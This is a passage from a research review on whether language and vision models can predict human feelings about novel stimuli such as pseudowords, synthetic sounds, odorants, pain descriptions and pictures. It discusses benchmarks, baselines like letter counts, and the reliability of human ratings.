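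Twenty scenarios produced 1,280 questions, half of which also showed a computer-generated facial expression. The team collected answers from 567 people, about 20 per question, and scored three models by how often they chose the majority's answer. On stories about safety and expectation, Claude 3 Opus picked the majority's emotion 79 percent of the time when told to reason step by step. The average participant chose the other participants' majority answer 69 percent of the time.

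Gandhi and colleagues call such results "superhuman", but the comparison favours any predictor that has learned the typical answer. If seven people in ten choose "relieved" for every story, a predictor that always names the majority's choice scores 100 percent, while the average person scores 70. Naming the majority's choice, like averaging other people's reports, doesn't require having feelings.

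Because the stories were new, the models could not recall what someone had written about Amy. But many texts describe disappointment at a rejection letter, and a model can combine those descriptions with the facts in the story. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) found a comparable ability outside emotion, as the largest models it tested drew human-like inferences from adjective–noun pairs that were new to them. The participants also judged what Amy would feel without being rejected themselves, so the correct answer was people's opinion about a feeling rather than a report of one.

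On the safety stories, the answers derived in advance from the theory matched people's choices of emotion only 41 percent of the time. Researchers who generate new items therefore still have to ask people about them.

The models in both studies are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated either study with current ones. The older models' successes are still evidence, but current models may succeed where they failed. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58 percent at inferring what had happened in the college-type stories, where people agreed 92 percent of the time.

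### Words that mean nothing

Pseudowords allow the next level of test because no one has written about how *floal* or *divords* feels. Gatti, Raveling and colleagues (2024) found in *Valence without meaning* that people still generally rated *floal* as positive and *divords* as negative.

The researchers used a program to scramble real words into 786,013 candidate stimuli that followed English spelling patterns. They then removed duplicates and any string that had its own entry in a model trained on web text, since even common typos acquire associations. From the remaining 483,553, they selected 1,500 spread evenly across the range of pleasantness that a statistical model predicted.

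The 167 participants saw six pseudowords at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.59, which the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts to about 0.74 for the whole group. People share these reactions, though not very strongly.

Waal and Cassani (2025), in *Is a cute puyfred cute?*, used the 1,500 pseudowords to test five language models. A language model splits a string into tokens, or chunks of text, and stores a list of numbers for each. For example, *brogmub* may become *bro*, *gm* and *ub*. Waal and Cassani averaged the stored numbers over each string's tokens, before the model had done any further processing. They then fitted a linear equation to more than 13,000 real English words with known valence:

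predicted valence = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The *x*'s are the model's numbers for a word, and the *w*'s are weights chosen to fit the human ratings. The researchers applied the same equation to the pseudowords without refitting it and compared its predictions with people's ratings. As a simple baseline, they replaced the model's numbers with 26 counts, one for each letter of the alphabet. They also tested FastText, an older method that builds a string's representation from its overlapping fragments.

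Many of the pseudowords were easy to recognize as altered real words. *Toutured* is *tortured* with one letter changed, and a person might just rate the real word. So Waal and Cassani also scored a "challenging set" of 309 pseudowords that can't be turned into a real word with one single-letter edit, but can be turned into at least three different real words with two. The table shows the rank correlations with human ratings.

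| Predictor | All 1,500 | Most negative quarter | Most positive quarter | Challenging set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counts | 0.411 | 0.188 | 0.100 | 0.549 |
| FastText | 0.287 | 0.168 | 0.138 | 0.299 |
| BERT (English) | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.132 | 0.331 |
| BERT (multilingual) | 0.364 | 0.249 | 0.187 | 0.381 |
| RoBERTa | 0.377 | 0.270 | 0.102 | 0.365 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.169 | 0.303 |
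| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.409 | 0.303 | 0.122 | 0.385 |

Counting letters did as well as the best language model on the full set and clearly better on the challenging one. LLaMA's score of 0.409 shows that it can partly predict how people feel about strings that no text describes. But the score gives no reason to credit LLaMA with experience, or with something like a feel for words, because a prediction from 26 letter counts, which involves no feeling, scores 0.411.

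The tie does not prove that LLaMA also relies on letters, since two predictors can reach the same score by getting different items right. It also does not prove that LLaMA lacks experience. A researcher could put both sets of predictions into one equation and check whether LLaMA's predictions improve on letter counts alone. They might, because LLaMA did better than letter counts among the most negative pseudowords, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Even if LLaMA clearly did better there, researchers would need to compare it with a better baseline, such as one that counts letter pairs, before drawing conclusions.

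Louwerse and Qu (2016), in *Estimating valence from the sound of a word*, found that words beginning with a nasal sound, such as *n*, tend to be negative in English, Dutch and German but positive in Chinese. When they asked people to rate neutral words, Dutch participants rated the nasal-first ones more negatively and Chinese participants rated them more positively. If nasals were unpleasant in themselves, both groups should have rated those words more negatively. The participants seem to have absorbed the statistics of their own language, which would explain how letters can predict their feelings.

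This makes pseudowords a weaker test of experience than they first seem, because although they are new, part of the human reaction to them comes from language, which is what a text-only model has most of. Letter counts predict reactions to real words much less accurately (Gatti and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11), because people react mainly to what those words mean.

Waal and Cassani also put 51 pseudowords into 100 sentences. In three of the models, the sentence almost entirely determined how positive the pseudoword's representation became, while in RoBERTa the pseudoword kept much of its own valence. An unpleasant pseudoword in a cheerful sentence also made some models' representation of the whole sentence slightly more negative. The sentences had no human ratings, so it's unclear which model behaves more like a person.

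### Larger models and other invented words

The models that Waal and Cassani tested were small, and the team read out stored numbers instead of asking questions. A large chatbot might do better. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) questioned larger models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, but about meaning, not feeling. In one experiment, Italian speakers saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords was closer to it in meaning. Across five models and two prompts, the models agreed with individual people on 48.5 to 58.8 percent of choices, where chance is 50 percent. FastText reached 66.3 percent.

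FastText had an advantage because the experiment's designers had used it to decide which pseudoword counted as related. Still, people's answers were partly predictable. Judging by how evenly people split on each item, always choosing the majority's answer would match an individual's answer roughly 70 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the failure may come from how text is split into tokens. GPT-4o receives *mesetta* as *mes* and *etta*, and *-etta* is a real Italian ending that means "small". It receives *silargloipe* as *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, which hide any such clue. They also suggest that the models had read too little Italian. Under either explanation, the failure would result from how the model takes in text and would have no bearing on whether it needed experience.

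Successful predictions about invented words can be just as hard to connect with experience. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) compared people's choices of which made-up words evoked a given sense or body part with predictions from learned word representations. The two agreed significantly for 6 of 11 categories. The highest correlation, 0.73, was for interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's body, a sense we would hardly expect such a predictor to have. Smell and touch were among the five categories without a significant result.

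*When the meaningless make sense* (Martínez-Tomás, Guasch and colleagues, 2026) provides a better set of stimuli for feelings, with valence and arousal ratings for 4,800 Spanish pseudowords and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.82. The researchers made four pseudowords from each of 1,200 real nouns. *Delicadeza* (delicacy) became *delicadura*, which keeps the root and adds a different real ending, then *delicadrua*, *dadeliceza* and *dadelicrua*, the last of which scrambles both parts. A test could compare how the accuracy of a model and of a letter-counting baseline changes from the first version to the last. But the ratings are now public, so they don't count as unpublished for any model trained after their release.

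### New music, pictures and flavours

Synthetic sounds seem a more promising test than pseudowords, because sounds are not made of language. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) collected people's ratings of 76 songs from two music generators, Suno and Stable Audio. The obvious next step would be to ask a text-only model to predict such ratings from a neutral description, which nobody seems to have done.

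A predictor might score fairly well on these songs just by working out which program made each one. Listeners tended to find songs more emotionally intense when they sounded more human (a correlation of 0.58), and Suno's songs sounded considerably more human than Stable Audio's.

The tests of language models on music use older material. *Exploring the Feasibility of LLMs for Automated Music Emotion Annotation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labelled the emotion of music less accurately than human experts. In *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Dai, Tan and Yang (2026) tested GPT-5 on 60 Western pop songs from before 2011. They scored it with *R*², which here is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. With no rated examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.699 for arousal and −0.801 for valence.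 Five examples raised the valence score to 0.188, and eighty raised it to 0.427.

*R*², unlike a correlation, penalises a predictor for using the scale differently from the raters, so a score of −0.801 does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 couldn't tell whether a song was cheerful. Since five examples removed most of the problem, GPT-5 may have been learning only how the raters used the numbers. The best version also gave GPT-5 the lyrics, an estimate from a small audio model, and a machine-written description of the music. Dai and colleagues had asked for descriptions that reflect "the listener's feelings", so the prompt contained part of the answer. The ratings also concern the emotion that people hear in a song, which may not be what they feel.

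Nowicki and colleagues included a set of AI-generated pictures in their study, but their models received the images themselves. Picture generators also mostly rearrange things that people have photographed and described many times. No comparable test with newly made flavours appears to exist. For smell, the nearest equivalent is a newly synthesised molecule, which a researcher can give to a model as a SMILES string.

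### A protocol that could carry weight

A team could test whether a text-only model can predict how unpleasant people will find 300 new synthetic sounds. The team should make the sounds after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and switch off its web search.

Test designers should avoid having a language model create the stimuli, or at least check what it has put into them, because they can contain clues that another language model easily picks up. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model invented words meant to suggest their meanings. People who spoke different languages could partly guess those meanings, but simulated participants based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better.

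The ratings have to stay private until testing is over, which includes keeping them out of prompts to any service that may train on what users send. If the prompts need rated examples to show the scale, they should come from sounds that don't count towards the score.

The next step is to check whether each stimulus closely resembles something that text already describes. With pseudowords, the team can count how many letters separate each item from the nearest real word. With sounds, they could ask listeners what each one resembles and then search for text about those things. If everyone says a new sound resembles nails on a blackboard, existing text may already describe how people react to it. Small changes to the stimuli, like the tenth of a semitone in the pitch study, help to expose memorised answers.

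The simple baselines might use loudness, pitch and roughness, fitted to older sounds. The team also needs two groups of people to predict what others will feel. Listeners hear each sound before predicting, while readers get only the text that the model gets. If listeners do better than readers, the text leaves out something useful for prediction. If readers do better than the model, one possible reason is their lifetime of hearing sounds, but any other difference between people and the model could also explain it.

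Finally, the team should write down the models, prompts, exclusions, scoring formula and main comparison before seeing any results. In Waal and Cassani's table, whether letter counts or language models do better depends on the column, so someone who picked the column afterwards could report either result. In the Italian experiment's test with two pseudowords, one of ten combinations of model and prompt beat chance, at *p* = 0.018. If all ten had been guessing, the probability of at least one result below 0.05 would have been about 40 percent, assuming independent tests. When Chen and colleagues restricted the analysis to items that every model had answered properly, the *p*-value for that combination rose to 0.052.

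Testing more sounds also makes the estimate more precise. With 50 sounds, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.61. With 300, the range narrows to about 0.30 to 0.49.

### Whether the stimulus was ever outside text

One objection could undermine all of these tests. To ask a text-only model about a sound, researchers must first encode the sound as text. According to this objection, no such test therefore involves a stimulus that text does not describe.

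The premise is true, but specifying a stimulus is different from reporting a reaction to it. "Two tones, at 1,000 and 1,070 hertz" identifies a sound without stating that many listeners would find it harsh. The experiment measures whether the model can infer that reaction from what it has read about similar sounds, so the encoding does not make the answer trivial.

The objection does have force when a lot of text accompanies the code itself. Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name colours, and it did worse when they gave it the same colours as coordinates in CIELAB, a scientific colour system, instead of as hex codes. They suspect that GPT-4 had learned colour names largely through hex codes, which appear in far more text than CIELAB coordinates because they fill the source code of web pages. A careful team would therefore try several encodings, including an unfamiliar one, and report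 how much the accuracy changes.

The objection succeeds for a quality unlike anything described. If people grew a new sense organ, no existing words would convey what it felt like, and a text-only model could only guess whether they would enjoy it. But anyone who had not yet grown the organ would also have to guess, however rich their other experiences. The model's failure would therefore show that the text left out information the predictor needed.

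## Smell, pain and other experiences rarely put into words

Everyone has smelled and felt things they would struggle to describe. People can report on these experiences, unlike those of a sense humans lack, and they provide another test of description fluency. A model that relies on description fluency should do worse where people have written little or can't agree on words. But someone who has smelled wet plaster knows whether they liked it, even if they can't name the smell.

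A lack of text about an experience is a different problem from a lack of agreement on what to call it. English speakers all have the word *cinnamon*, but they use it less often than *coffee*. Researchers can measure the amount of text by counting, and agreement by codability, which is how far speakers agree on a name for the same stimulus.

### How far people agree on a name

To measure codability, researchers ask a group of speakers to name a stimulus and then calculate Simpson's diversity index from the answers, as *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* explains:

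codability = Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

*N* is the total number of answers, *n* is the number of people who gave a particular name, and the sum runs over all the names. The result is the probability that two different speakers picked at random gave the same name.

Suppose 20 people sniff a jar. If all of them say "coffee", codability is 1. If ten say "coffee" and ten say "chocolate", codability is (10 × 9 + 10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 0.47. If they give 20 different names, every *n* is 1 and codability is 0.

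The index measures agreement, so 20 people who all mistake banana for pear also score 1. *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*, a study of wine and coffee experts, therefore also considers how short the descriptions are, whether the language has dedicated words, and whether the answers are correct. It distinguishes words that name a smell's source, such as *fruity*, from words that evaluate it, such as *disgusting*. If all 20 people call a smell "disgusting", that word already states the feeling the model has to predict, so experimenters should calculate codability without such words.

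### Languages differ in their words for smell

An experience is *ineffable* if it is difficult or impossible to put into words. Stephen Levinson and Asifa Majid have argued that some senses are more ineffable than others, and smell is the usual example. Majid (2021), in *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, reviews the evidence from English. In a collection of almost 8 million words of writing about the Lake District, researchers found 28,445 descriptions of sights, 1,480 of sounds and 78 of smells. People often misname even chocolate, coffee and banana when they sniff them from an opaque jar.

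But smell is easier to describe in some other languages. Jahai, spoken by hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, has 12 basic smell words. One covers blood, raw meat and fish, while another covers petrol, smoke and bat droppings. English speakers would call all of these stinky. Majid and Niclas Burenhult found in 2014 that Jahai speakers named smells about as easily as colours, while English speakers struggled with smells. Majid describes a later comparison in which Jahai speakers agreed more on smell names than Dutch speakers did and answered six times faster.

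Researchers also recorded people's faces during the same naming task. Jahai and Dutch speakers initially reacted to the smells in the same way, despite describing them so differently. This helps the test design because it suggests that the words available for a smell can vary a lot while the immediate feeling stays the same.

A model might then do better when prompted in a language with many smell words. Makri and colleagues translated one of their tasks into 21 languages. In it, models choose which of 138 words describe a molecule. They scored highest in English, followed by French, Spanish and Russian, and lower in Korean, Chinese and Swahili. Majid's map of languages with sizeable smell vocabularies includes Swahili, so the richer vocabulary didn't produce a better score. The amount of text the models were trained on in each language probably mattered more. However, GPT-5.2 had translated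 the word list from English, so the models could not use the categories Swahili speakers would choose.

### What language models know about smell

The benchmark by Makri and colleagues has 1,010 questions across eight tasks, one of which consists of pairs such as 2-hydroxybenzaldehyde and ethyl hexanoate. The table lists the best score on each task among the 21 model configurations when they were given the compounds' names. Two tasks allow several correct labels, so they are scored with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong labels.

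| Task | Questions | Chance | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a molecule smells at all | 175 | 50% | 92.0% |
| Pick the main description from four | 175 | 25% | 80.0% |
| Pick the stronger-smelling of two molecules | 175 | 50% | 74.9% |
| Pick the more pleasant of two molecules | 175 | 50% | 74.9% |
| Pick all the words that apply from 138 | 100 | – | 42.2 (F1) |
| Judge how similar two mixtures smell | 100 | 25% | 35.0% |
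| Pick the smell receptors that a molecule activates | 80 | – | 52.8 (F1) |
| Identify a food or other source from its molecules | 30 | 25% | 80.0% |

Each pleasantness pair combines a molecule that people rated above the median with one they rated below it, and the two ratings differ by at least 10 points. The configurations scored between 70.3 and 74.9 percent on these pairs, a surprisingly narrow range given how much they differed elsewhere. Llama 3.3 70B came last overall with 52.7 percent and GPT-5.2 Pro came third with 62.2, but both scored 72.0 percent on pleasantness.

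The results for individual pairs help to explain this. All 21 configurations chose correctly on 104 pairs and wrongly on 25. On the other 46, they were right about half the time on average, about the same as guessing. The models therefore seem to share some knowledge or rule that leads them to the same answer on 129 of the 175 pairs, and about 80 percent of those answers are right. Where it gives no clear answer, the stronger models do little better than the weaker ones.

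Counting atoms on the 25 pairs that every configuration got wrong could help explain the shared mistakes. If the count also gives the wrong answers, the models may be using a similar rule of thumb about structure. If not, the mistakes may come from text about related compounds, as perhaps happened with pyrazine.

The models' choice of descriptive words also suggests that they rely on text. They did best with *sulfurous*, which follows fairly directly from the presence of sulfur, and scored below 0.10 on average with *spicy*. Eleven configurations never chose *spicy* in the nine questions where it applied. In the successes that Makri and colleagues examined, the models worked from the molecules' names. For example, one model went from *1,2-dihydroperillaldehyde* to the better-known perillaldehyde and from there to cumin. *Spicy* is a common word, so the shortage must be of text that connects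 it to these particular molecules.

The human pleasantness ratings come from a study published in 2017, so they may have been in the models' training data. The models can't have memorised the ratings thoroughly, or they would not all have missed 25 pairs, but partial memorisation could still have raised their scores.

### Names, SMILES strings and a puzzle in the scores

The overall advantage of names over SMILES strings ranged from 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. Pleasantness was among the tasks with the largest gaps, yet the models' ratings of pleasantness correlated with human ratings about equally well in both formats. This is odd because the choice and the ratings came from the same answer, so a model that rates molecules equally well in both formats should also choose between them equally well.

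The scoring method may explain part of the difference. The scoring program took the model's choice from the first piece of text in its answer and the ratings from the last two numbers. It counted an empty answer as a wrong choice but left it out of the correlation. If models gave more empty answers to SMILES strings, their accuracy would fall while their correlation stayed the same.

The wording of the SMILES prompt could have the same effect. Its instructions were to select one of the SMILES strings and then respond with "the selected compound name". A model that replied with the name, or with a different valid SMILES string for the same molecule, might have been marked wrong despite choosing correctly.

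The gap could also be real, since ratings can correlate across all the molecules even if they put some pairs in the wrong order. To find out, researchers could ignore the model's stated choice and count the molecule it rated higher as its answer. If the gap then disappeared, the pleasantness task would provide no evidence that the models depend on names.

Even a test with SMILES strings would not remove the influence of text. A strong model may work out a compound's name from its structure and then use what people have written about it. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all kept more than 95 percent of their overall accuracy when they received SMILES strings. Models can also apply textbook rules. *Olfactory Perception in Relation to the Physicochemical Odor Space* mentions that many esters smell sweet or fruity, and the ester group is easy to spot in the string for ethyl hexanoate,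 CCCCCC(=O)OCC. A model that uses this rule is still relying on people's descriptions of smells, because the rule is a summary of them.

### Predicting pleasantness from the molecule alone

Specialised programs predict how smells feel without reading any prose. Zarzo describes a 2007 study in which Khan and colleagues calculated 1,513 physical and chemical properties for 1,565 odorous molecules. The team used principal component analysis, without any human ratings, to find the single axis along which the molecules differed most. When they placed 144 chemicals on this axis, the chemicals' positions correlated at 0.49 with how pleasant people found them. The number of non-hydrogen atoms contributed heavily to the axis.

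A correlation of 0.49 corresponds to about 24 percent of the variation in pleasantness. Some of what people like about smells therefore follows from chemistry, and a predictor can capture it without any testimony. *Humans and Mice Express Similar Olfactory Preferences* provides further evidence, since mice cannot have learned their preferences from language.

Other programs learn from human ratings. Keller and colleagues (2017) reported on a competition to predict the intensity, pleasantness and 19 other qualities of 476 odorants from their molecular features. The benchmark by Makri and colleagues takes its pleasantness ratings from this study, so researchers can compare chatbots and specialised programs on the same molecules. An electronic nose has a form of sensory access, since it analyses vapour with chemical sensors. *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose* reports that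 one predicted how pleasant both Israelis and Ethiopians would find new odorants, about as accurately as a new human smeller would.

These successes show that a predictor can reach this level of accuracy without feeling anything. But the programs had detailed measurements of each molecule, so the results don't show that text is enough. Most of the programs also learned from the reactions of people who had smelled other molecules, so their predictions drew on human experience. Comparing the programs with one new smeller is also a modest test, because a single person's rating is a noisy guide to the average.

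They also change how we should interpret a chatbot's failure. If a program that feels nothing can predict a reaction better than the chatbot, something other than missing feelings must explain the chatbot's errors.

When Makri and colleagues tested models on mixtures of molecules, the models mostly compared the two lists of ingredients and judged mixtures to be different if they shared few molecules. But 9 of the 25 pairs that people thought smelled most similar had no molecule in common. No configuration beat chance on the pairs that people found similar, and across all pairs the best correlation with human judgments was about 0.35.

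Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances*, did better than the chatbots by combining programs that competing teams had trained on human similarity ratings. The combined predictions for 46 hidden pairs of mixtures correlated with human judgments at 0.57. The correlation rose to 0.61 when the researchers kept only features based on odour words for single molecules, such as *fruity* or *nutty*. The comparison with the chatbots is rough because they were tested on different pairs, and with only 46 pairs, the true correlation for the second result could be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.77. Still, descriptions of the separate molecules evidently contain much of the information needed to compare the mixtures, so the chatbots probably had trouble combining it.

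### Matching smells with descriptions

Kurfalı and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of smells*, tested whether language models can work out from text how similar smells are. According to Makri and colleagues, Kurfalı's team compared older word-based methods with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on three sets of odour data. GPT-4o did particularly well where the similarities came from people's judgments about words.

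A language model did less well when its answers were compared with ratings from a panel that had smelled the substances. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived Similarity Scores*, gave GPT-4o-mini only the names of 160 odours and asked how similar the odours were. Its answers for 12,720 pairs correlated at 0.33 with similarities calculated from the panel's ratings. The weaker result fits description fluency, but GPT-4o-mini is also a smaller model, which could explain the difference.

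In *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 40 participants sniffed scents and described them aloud in their own words, and a system tried to identify each scent from a set of 20. The system turned each description into an embedding and picked the scent whose stored text had the most similar embedding. It was right 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent expected from random guessing. When one participant described rosemary as a fresh, green plant for stew or chicken, the system guessed eucalyptus.

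That mistake may have more to do with the system than with smell. Its stored text for rosemary listed the essential oil, the plant's Latin name and a chemical registry number, but almost nothing about what rosemary smells like. General-purpose embeddings may also be poorly suited to the task. In *Grounding olfactory perception in language*, Mascart, Tran and colleagues found that two other embedding models could barely distinguish descriptions of the same molecule from descriptions of two random ones. Further training, using only text descriptions of odours, improved them considerably.

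### Pain and sensations inside the body

Pain is another common experience that people find hard to describe. Ronald Melzack tried to supply the words with the McGill Pain Questionnaire, published in 1975. It contains 78 words in 20 groups, each ordered from least to most intense, according to *Assessment of symptoms in myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome*. Patients pick the word in each group that best fits their pain, or skip the group if none does. The pain score is the sum of the chosen words' positions within their groups. *Disrupted Sensorimotor Network Integration in Women With Fibromyalgia* gives examples of words for the sensation (*throbbing*, *burning*), its emotional effect (*tiring*, *punishing*) and its overall severity.

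People agree more on words when they choose from a fixed list. Twenty patients who would each describe a pain differently may well choose the same word from a group of four. Researchers therefore can't compare codability measured by the questionnaire with codability measured by free naming.

Researchers could also use the questionnaire to test models, by asking which words people with a certain condition choose. But doctors have used it for half a century, so the patterns for well-studied conditions are probably in the medical literature, where a model could have learned them. A better test would ask about pain produced in a laboratory by an unusual combination of heat and pressure. Ordinary written descriptions of injuries would be too easy, since people born unable to feel pain rate them much as everyone else does.

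Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal numbers distinguish pain from other states, using sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The main set has 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 about other things, such as fear or a painless bodily sensation. They subtracted the model's average numbers for the non-pain sentences from its average numbers for the pain sentences to get a "pain direction". They also wrote extra sentences about injuries that explicitly do not hurt, to check that the direction tracks pain and not just words for injuries.

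As a baseline, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) replaces the model's internal numbers with static word embeddings, which give each word the same numbers in every sentence. If the embeddings separate pain sentences from the others equally well, the separation requires only information about which words tend to occur together.

Researchers have also asked models to rate how strongly people experience a word's meaning through interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that models gave higher ratings than people did to words that evoke emotion indirectly, such as *burden* and *poem*, and lower ratings to *leukemia* and *rabies*. Perhaps models rated the diseases lower because most text about them covers causes and treatment rather than how they feel.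 Lack of experience is a poor explanation, because hardly any of the human raters would have had rabies either.

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. In an earlier study, more than 500 people rated the beauty of 347 pictures and reported their emotions and bodily sensations. Abe and colleagues showed the pictures to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked them the same questions.

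The models did well on beauty. Their average ratings rose and fell with people's, although they were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale. The models also largely matched people on which emotions accompany beauty, such as joy and admiration.

The models' answers about the body were quite different from people's. People reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen, and nowhere else, for more beautiful pictures. Most of the model conditions lacked this link and instead associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. People's arousal ratings correlated only with sensations in the lower abdomen, while the models' often correlated with sensations all over the body.

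Description fluency predicts roughly this pattern, because people write about joy at a beautiful view far more often than about their upper abdomen. Abe and colleagues suggest gaps in the training data and side effects of alignment training as causes. Developers often train models to deny having bodies, and the models in this study answered the same questions as the participants instead of predicting the participants' answers. The study would be worth repeating with newer models that are asked explicitly what people would report.

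Noise in the human data could also create some of the difference, because it pushes correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between beauty and sensations in people's feet were −0.30, with more beauty going with weaker sensations. If the beauty ratings had a reliability of 0.9 and the foot ratings only 0.1, the observed correlation would be −0.09, too small to be statistically significant with 347 pictures. So people may share some of the models' associations even if the ratings are too noisy to detect them. But noise in the human ratings cannot explain why most models lacked the link with the upper abdomen that appeared in people.

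### When people disagree about the rating

The whole design has the same problem, because people may rate hard-to-name experiences less consistently, and then even a perfect predictor would score lower on them. In an invented example, a model's valence predictions correlate with human ratings at 0.85 for pictures and 0.60 for smells, and the ratings have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.50. The model has captured 76 percent of the explainable variance for pictures (0.85²/0.95) and 72 percent for smells (0.60²/0.50), so nearly all of the drop in correlation comes from the lower reliability of the smell ratings.

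Researchers cannot infer how reliable people's ratings of an experience are from its codability, which is how consistently people name it. Twenty people might give a rotten smell 20 different names but all rate it as unpleasant. Researchers therefore have to measure both codability and reliability for the same items.

Averaging ratings from more people can raise a low reliability. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, the average of ten people has a reliability of 0.91. If they correlate at 0.2, the average needs forty people to reach the same reliability. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* describes a project in which 140 people rated 159 odorants on 146 descriptions, such as "burnt rubber" and "wet dog". The average profiles were similar across different sets of raters, even though people find smells hard to name.

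Having the same people rate each smell twice also helps, because it shows whether each person's ratings are consistent. Satarifard and colleagues checked this by comparing the first and second halves of each participant's trials. If people are consistent but still disagree with one another, the disagreement reflects real differences between them. Majid notes that genes may cause some of these differences, since people vary in which smell receptors they have. A model without information about the individual cannot predict such differences, whether or not it has experienced smells.

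Scores for free descriptions need a similar correction. Mascart and colleagues compared descriptions that different people had written of the same molecule. On a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100, the human descriptions scored 59 against each other, so the fair target for the language model's descriptions was 59 rather than 100. The model, which wrote its descriptions from labels predicted by another program, scored 46 against the human ones.

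Smells and pictures also differ in more than codability, since the model gets a chemical name for a smell and perhaps the image itself for a picture. A better study would use only smells, with a few hundred odorants that differ in codability and in how often people write about them, and enough raters for each odorant to make the averages reliable. Researchers could then test whether the model makes larger errors on odorants that people describe less often.

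Researchers should run the same analysis on a program that predicts pleasantness from molecular structure. If the program's errors grow on the same odorants, those smells are harder to predict in general. If only the language model gets worse, the likelier cause is that people rarely describe those smells.

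## Predicting feelings about pictures from the image and from a caption

Although no chatbot can smell an odorant, many models can process photographs. Researchers can therefore give one predictor a picture and another a caption of it, and compare how well each predicts what people feel.

Most of the evidence on predicting feelings from the image comes from Conwell and colleagues, who tested 180 vision networks. Many had learned to recognise objects, and none had been trained to predict feelings.

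### Reading ratings out of a vision network

A typical network in the study had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories. It processes a picture in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called *features*. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, and later ones to more complex things such as faces or wheels. The researchers left the network unchanged and recorded the features each of the 900 OASIS pictures produced at every layer.

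They then set one picture aside and used the other 899 to fit a linear equation like the one Waal and Cassani used for pseudowords, choosing a weight for each feature to match the average human ratings. This equation gave a prediction for the picture left out. After doing this for every picture, the researchers correlated the 900 predictions with the real ratings.

Waal and Cassani had thousands of rated words to fit their equation to, but a vision network can have many more features than there are rated pictures. Conwell and colleagues compressed the largest layers to 5,830 numbers per picture with a random projection, a method that nearly preserves the distances between pictures. With 5,830 weights and only 899 ratings, an ordinary regression could match the ratings perfectly even if the features were random, and its prediction for the missing picture would be worthless. The team therefore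 used ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise this total:

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalizes large weights, so the equation mostly keeps patterns that hold across many pictures. The team set λ to 10,000 after trying several values on a network they excluded from the results.

The scores are probably a little too high. For each network, the team reported only the best layer, which they picked by its score on the same pictures. OASIS also has several pictures on some themes, so the 899 may include one very similar to the picture left out. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments*, checked for similar pictures in their own set of 1,544 pictures of rooms, streets and other built spaces. They found 33 groups of pictures showing the same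 place and labelled them so that an analysis can keep each group together.

### How much of the reaction vision predicts

The table gives the average results for 72 networks trained to recognise objects. The second picture set contains 512 images of art, faces, landscapes and buildings. The last column uses the formula of Conwell and colleagues.

| Rating | Pictures | Average correlation | Explainable variance explained |
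|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | OASIS | 0.663 | 45% |
| Arousal | OASIS | 0.688 | 51% |
| Beauty | OASIS | 0.746 | 57% |
| Beauty | Second set | 0.671 | 61% |

The four rows average 53.5 percent, and the best purely visual network reached 72.9 percent. An earlier conference version, *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), gives 53 and 72 percent. The classical formula would lower the average to about 51 percent, mainly because people agreed less about the second set.

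The team also compared the networks with individual participants, by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The average network came closer to the group than 78 percent of participants did for arousal and 74 percent for beauty, but only 17 percent for valence. So for valence, most people's own feelings predicted the group's feelings better than an object recogniser did. The networks had an advantage in this comparison because they were predicting the average, while participants were only reporting what they felt.

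Learning from many other pictures to tell things apart made the networks' predictions more accurate. Each of the 72 networks had an untrained twin with the same structure but random settings, and every trained network beat its twin on every rating. Later layers also did much better than early ones, with the correlation rising by 0.42 on average from the first layer to the last. Brightness and colour are available to the early layers too, so the networks weren't relying only on shortcuts like "bright pictures are nicer".

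An object recogniser might have benefited from learning words, because it is trained with labels such as "spider" or "gun". To check this, the team tested 22 networks trained on pictures without labels. These networks had an average correlation of 0.688, compared with 0.685 for networks trained with labels.

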